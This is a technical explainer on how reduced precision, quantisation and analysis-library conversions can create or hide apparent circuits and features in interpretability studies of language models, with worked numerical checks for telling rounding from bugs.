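These errors can be serious even if a model's average performance barely changes. Micikevicius and colleagues converted a trained 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, which had a perplexity of 10.19 in BF16, to E4M3. Perplexity rose to 10.29 when they converted only the inputs to matrix products. When they also converted the inputs to the residual additions, it rose to 12.59 without scaling factors but only to 10.44 with a separate scaling factor for each set of values. Scaling moves values into the range that FP8 represents best, but it doesn't add fraction bits, so small contributions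 can still disappear when added to large ones.

### Running ACDC in 8 bits

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PAHQ*, tested whether lower precision could speed up ACDC. They compared ordinary ACDC with a version that ran everything in 8 bits. Their own method, per-attention-head quantisation (PAHQ), runs most heads in 8 bits but keeps the head under test in FP32.

They scored each search by its agreement with a circuit found by hand, using a measure called AUC-ROC. Across a range of thresholds, it compares the share of the reference circuit's edges that a search keeps with the share of other edges that it wrongly keeps. A perfect search scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.5. These are the results with KL divergence as the objective:

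| Search | Indirect object | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ACDC | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Everything in 8 bits | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| PAHQ | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

In the greater-than task, the model predicts a plausible end year for a war that began in a year such as 1517, and in the docstring task it completes the documentation of Python code. PAHQ reduced the running time for the indirect-object task from 99 minutes to 21.

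In a separate comparison on the indirect-object task, Wang and colleagues varied the number of bits used for the rest of the network:

| Bits | AUC-ROC | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.61 | 6% |
| 8 | 0.93 | 54% |
| 16 | 0.96 | 55% |

The 8-bit score is 0.93 here and 0.96 in the main results, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. The drop at 4 bits is much larger. Even if the tested head produces an accurate signal, rounding in later layers can remove it.

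The reference circuit was found by hand, and Conmy and colleagues warn that such circuits probably include unnecessary edges and miss important ones. Wang and colleagues therefore also measured how faithfully each circuit reproduced the model's behaviour on its own. On the indirect-object task, ordinary ACDC scored 0.92, the all-8-bit version 0.27 and PAHQ 0.85, so the loss at 8 bits doesn't depend only on the choice of reference circuit.

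Other choices in the analysis can matter as much as precision. Conmy and colleagues reported an AUC-ROC of 0.869 for ACDC on the indirect-object task, compared with 0.98 in the PAHQ experiments, which prepared the data differently. Their score fell to 0.539, about as low as the all-8-bit result, when they replaced values with zeros instead of corrupted activations.

### Why the circuit disappeared

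One of the two reasons Wang and colleagues give for the 8-bit failure is underflow. They take the smallest step in E4M3 to be $2^{-6}$, or 0.0156, which is larger than many ACDC thresholds. But $2^{-6}$ is only the smallest number that E4M3 stores at full precision. Below it, the format also has numbers spaced $2^{-9}$ (0.00195) apart. *ZYFA* (2026), a study of FP8 attention kernels, explains that values become zero only below $2^{-10}$, or 0.00098.

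The thresholds in the PAHQ experiments ranged from 0.001 to 3.16. A final change small enough to round to zero in E4M3 was therefore below every threshold, and ACDC would have cut the edge even without the rounding. Underflow earlier in the calculation could still cause errors. Wang and colleagues also write that underflow makes ACDC fail to cut an edge, but under their own rule ACDC always cuts an edge when the change is zero.

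Their second reason, absorption, is more convincing. Near 20, E4M3 numbers are 2 apart, so rounding two outputs before subtracting them can erase a difference far larger than 0.00098. They also slightly overstate this effect by claiming that a number disappears completely when added to one whose exponent is at least 3 higher. The exponents of 8 and 1 differ by 3, but E4M3 can represent their sum, 9.

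It is also unclear how much of PAHQ's recovery comes from the higher precision of the head under test. PAHQ also keeps feed-forward blocks and other non-attention components in BF16, and converts all heads' queries, keys and values to FP32 before combining them. The all-8-bit version does neither. A cleaner test would change only the precision of the head under test.

The low score is a measurement artefact, whatever the exact mechanism. All the searches examined the same trained GPT-2, and ordinary ACDC found the circuit in it, so the difference must come from the arithmetic of the analysis.

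However, an 8-bit copy of GPT-2 doesn't compute exactly the same function as the original. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy fell substantially when they converted the circuit's own heads to 8 bits, so the search results may partly be an accurate description of a damaged copy. It would be a mistake to conclude from them that the original GPT-2 lacks the circuit.

### What analysis software changes

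The software used to inspect a model can change the numbers an analyst sees, even at full precision. Switching to eager attention to read the attention weights changes the rounding, and the library may omit a learned sink entry from the weights it returns or treat fully masked rows differently.

TransformerLens also changes the weights in some modes. Its older interface reimplemented each type of model, and TransformerLens describes any difference from Hugging Face's version as a potential source of bugs. The older interface also converted the weights by default. Version 3 instead runs Hugging Face's own code with the original weights, and TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* explains how to turn the conversions back on:

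| Conversion | Why the model's predictions stay the same |
|---|---|
| Fold the scale and bias of a normalisation step into the next layer | The next layer multiplies by the combined weights |
| Centre the weights that write to the residual stream, so that each output averages zero | LayerNorm subtracts the average anyway |
| Centre the output weights, so that the logits average zero | Softmax ignores a number added to every logit |
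| Move each head's value bias into its output bias | The attention weights sum to 1 |

For the first conversion, let $\hat x$ be the normalised vector, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ the learned scale and bias, and $W$ and $b$ the next layer's weights and bias. Then

$$W(\gamma\odot\hat x+\beta)+b=(W\operatorname{diag}(\gamma))\,\hat x+(W\beta+b).$$

All four preserve the output of a model with LayerNorm and ordinary softmax, but not of every model. Some normalisation steps don't subtract the average, so centring the writing weights would change their output. If attention includes a learned sink logit, the weights on real tokens sum to less than 1, and moving the value bias would add too much of it.

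Equivalent weights can still produce different results when analysed. Direct logit attribution estimates how much a head raises a logit by multiplying the head's output by the model's output weights. Suppose the head writes 1 to each of two coordinates, the last normalisation step scales them by 3 and 0.5, and both output weights are 1. The estimated contribution is 2 with the original output weights and 3.5 with the scales folded into them. The folded result is correct because the model applies those scales.

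An analyst who moves this kind of code from the older interface to version 3 without turning on the conversions could therefore get different head contributions from an unchanged model, for reasons unrelated to rounding.

### Noise floors and the FP64 test

To tell an ordinary rounding difference from a programming error, an analyst needs to know how large rounding differences usually are. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* gives these figures for the largest difference between its outputs and Hugging Face's:

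| Setup | Usual largest difference |
|---|---|
| FP32, eager attention | Below 0.00005 |
| FP32, PyTorch's fused attention | Below 0.0005 |
| BF16, eager attention | Below 0.01 |

With FP32 and eager attention, TransformerLens treats any difference of 0.0001 or more as suspicious.

These figures are useful starting points, but noise floors depend on the model and the size of its outputs. BF16 numbers between 2 and 4 are 0.0156 apart, so a last-bit difference between two programs' logits in that range exceeds the BF16 figure. Analysts should measure the noise floor for their own model, prompts and metric.

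A small difference between two programs can also come from a bug. TransformerLens recommends running both in FP64 to distinguish a bug from rounding. A difference that shrinks by about eight orders of magnitude came from rounding, while one that stays about the same means the programs are computing different functions.

FP64 has 29 more fraction bits than FP32, so its rounding errors are about $2^{29}$, or 540 million, times smaller. A difference of 0.00003 caused by rounding should therefore fall to around $6\times10^{-14}$ in FP64. If one program still performs a step in FP32, the difference won't shrink that much, even though rounding caused it.

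In *Differences between implementations*, a discussion on PyTorch's forum, a user was suspicious of FP32 errors of around 0.01. A respondent pointed out that the user had added up many small errors, and recommended the same test, expecting the error to shrink by a factor of about ten million. The size of a difference alone doesn't reliably indicate its cause.

If the FP64 test points to a bug, TransformerLens recommends comparing the programs layer by layer to find where their values first differ. Some of the bugs on its list could easily be mistaken for properties of the model. For example, some models limit their attention scores by replacing each score $s$ with $c\tanh(s/c)$. With $c=50$, scores of 100 and 90 become 48.2 and 47.3, which give attention weights of 0.70 and 0.30. A program that omits this step gives the first position more than 99.99% of the attention, so an analyst would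 report a sharply focused head that the real model doesn't have.

### When a tiny error selects another expert

Mixture-of-experts models need extra care. In these models, a small router scores several alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and sends each token to the highest-scoring few. If two experts score 1.5001 and 1.5000, a tiny error can reverse their order and send the token through different weights.

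TransformerLens' *Special Cases* describes this problem in Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts language model. In half precision, the differences between TransformerLens' logits and the standard implementation's had a standard deviation of about 0.002. *Special Cases* suggests using the original weights without conversions or increasing the precision.

A standard deviation may not show that most tokens have tiny errors while a few are routed to a different expert and have large ones. Patching a head can also change the expert when the routing decision is close, which makes the head look important. Analysts should therefore record which experts each run selects and examine the tokens where they differ.

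### Attribution graphs with frozen attention

Some methods hold part of the model fixed. Attribution graphs, for example, break a model's computation into features and trace how one feature influences another. Features are directions in the model's hidden vectors that often correspond to recognisable concepts. To keep the influences between features linear, researchers record the attention weights from one run and treat them as constants.

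According to Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, the graph doesn't explain why a head attended to a particular position, and it doesn't show which heads carried a given influence, because it adds the heads' contributions together.

Suppose a head attends to two positions whose values contribute 1 and 0 to a logit. A feature raises the first position's score by 2, which increases its attention weight from 0.5 to 0.88. Removing the feature would lower the head's contribution from 0.88 to 0.5. But if the attention weight is frozen at 0.88, removing the feature appears to have no effect through that score.

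Kamath and colleagues give an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The original graph showed that the information came from the earlier "Sally", but not how the model had found that word, which is the central step of an induction circuit.

To recover the missing step, they break each attention score into interactions between features. If the vector at the attending position is $\sum_i a_i f_i$ and the vector at the position being read is $\sum_j b_j g_j$, the score is

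$$s=\sum_{i,j}a_i b_j\,f_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,g_j,$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the query and key matrices. In practice, there are also bias terms and a remainder that the features don't explain. Kamath and colleagues separately calculate how much each head contributes to each influence in the graph.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-and-uncle feature in the keys of 3% to 10% of heads, the model predicted generic aunts' names instead of "Sally". When they also froze the other heads' attention, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads for the same effect. They suspect that other heads normally compensate by changing where they attend, which freezing prevents.

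The method still explains attention scores better than attention weights. Softmax normalizes scores across positions, so a position may receive attention because its own score is high or because the others are low. Finding the features that lower the other scores still requires manual inspection.

A graph with frozen attention takes attention patterns as given, so it wouldn't explain GPT-2's attention sink or the single-token attention that inaccurate FlashAttention-3 gradients produced.

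### Do findings transfer to quantised models?

Analysts often study a model in 16 or 32 bits while users run a quantised version. Research on whether the findings also hold for the quantised version is still limited. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) describes work applying interpretability tools to quantised models as preliminary, with separate studies of refusal, truthfulness and the return of knowledge that models were trained to forget.

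Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, tested features found by sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's hidden vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Duan kept the autoencoder fixed, rounded the model's weights and ran both versions of the model on the same text. A feature survived if its activations in the two versions had a correlation above 0.9:

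| Bits per weight | Features surviving in Pythia-70M | Features surviving in Gemma-2-2B | Change in Gemma's perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | 12.4% | +46.1% |

At 6 bits, nearly half of Gemma's features fell below the cut-off, although perplexity rose only slightly. Most of the affected features became less precise rather than disappearing, and none of Gemma's had a correlation below 0.5. Features with strong peaks were much more likely to stay above the cut-off. In Gemma, 92% of the quarter with the highest peaks did so, compared with 5% of the quarter with the lowest.

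The survival percentages depend on the cut-off. For Pythia at 6 bits, survival falls from 80% at a cut-off of 0.8 to 44% at 0.95. The perplexity results also need caution, because Gemma's starting perplexity was 459, far worse than the much smaller Pythia model's 68. A second method lowered Gemma's starting perplexity to 46 and again showed an improvement at 7 bits, but a starting value as high as 459 suggests a problem with the evaluation. The feature results don't depend on perplexity because they compare activations directly.

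Duan also checked that comparing the FP16 model with itself gave a correlation of exactly 1. This shows that the analysis program didn't create differences, but it doesn't measure the noise from changing the kernel or batch size. The fixed autoencoder is another limitation, because if quantisation slightly rotates a feature's direction, the autoencoder may read it poorly even though the model still uses it. Duan didn't test whether the altered features still have the same effects on the model's behaviour.

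A pilot experiment in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) found large changes even at 8 bits. It measured how similar a model's internal representations of different emotions were to one another, first in FP16 and then in 8-bit integers. The correlation between the two sets of similarities was only 0.215 in Mistral 7B and 0.527 in Llama 3.1 8B. The method uses text generation, so part of the change could come from the two versions writing different text. Duan avoided this problem by giving both versions identical tokens.

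A preference can also shift while a model remains fluent. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) studied models that had picked up a preference subliminally, meaning from training data that never stated it. Quantising them to 8 bits made no difference, but quantising to 4 bits shifted the preference. At 3 bits even the original model's answers deteriorated, and at 2 bits it broke down. The experiments included versions with the rounding errors reversed or shuffled, which helps separate the effect of the errors' size from that of their pattern.

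These studies examine features, representations and preferences, not complete circuits. To test whether a circuit transfers, researchers could search for it separately in the original and quantised models, then patch the same components in both. They should run both analyses in high-precision arithmetic, using the rounded weights for the quantised model. Otherwise, as in the 8-bit ACDC search, they couldn't tell whether the circuit had changed or the analysis had failed to find it.

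### Checking one claimed head

Suppose an analyst patches a head in a BF16 model, finds that the patch changes the difference between two logits by 0.03, and claims that the head belongs to a circuit. The following checks would show how much of that change comes from the arithmetic or the code.

The analyst first removes any padding, records which weight conversions are active, and repeats the patched and unpatched runs in FP32 and FP64 with eager attention. Suppose the head's effect is 0.0210 in both. The effect is then real in the stored weights, and BF16 had exaggerated it by about 40%. If it had vanished at higher precision, it would have been a product of BF16 arithmetic. It could still matter to users of a BF16 program, but it wouldn't be evidence of a mechanism in the weights.

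The analyst repeats the FP32 run with fused attention and gets 0.0212, which is close to the original result. For 16-bit runs, the analyst needs to know exactly what each kernel does, because changing kernels can also change the precision. According to PyTorch, its step-by-step attention converts FP16 and BF16 inputs to FP32 for the calculation and rounds the result at the end.

Gradient-based attribution needs a similar check because, in some models, batching examples together changes their individual gradients. Bergson's *Numerical Stability* describes a diagnostic that first replaces the fused attention kernel and then, if necessary, uses higher precision.

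**Compare the effect with the noise floor.** The effect depends on four logits, two from each run. If each logit can differ by up to the noise floor, two programs' measurements of the effect can differ by up to four times that amount. TransformerLens' figures give these limits:

| Setup | Largest likely disagreement about the effect |
|---|---|
| FP32, eager attention | 0.0002 |
| FP32, PyTorch's fused attention | 0.002 |
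| BF16, eager attention | 0.04 |

An effect of 0.021 is far above both FP32 limits but below the BF16 limit, so the original measurement was too imprecise to support the claim. Averaging over many prompts would reduce random errors but not systematic ones.

**Claims about learning require retraining.** The first three checks can show that the head has this effect in the trained model, but not that BF16 training caused it. To test the cause, the analyst needs matched pairs of models trained in BF16 and FP32, with several random seeds. The analyst should then run the same FP32 analysis on every model and match heads by what they do, since similar heads may have a different index in each model. If this type of head appears in the BF16 models for nearly every seed but rarely in the FP32 models, it is probably a learned artefact. If its presence varies with the seed in both formats, there is little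 reason to attribute it to the arithmetic.
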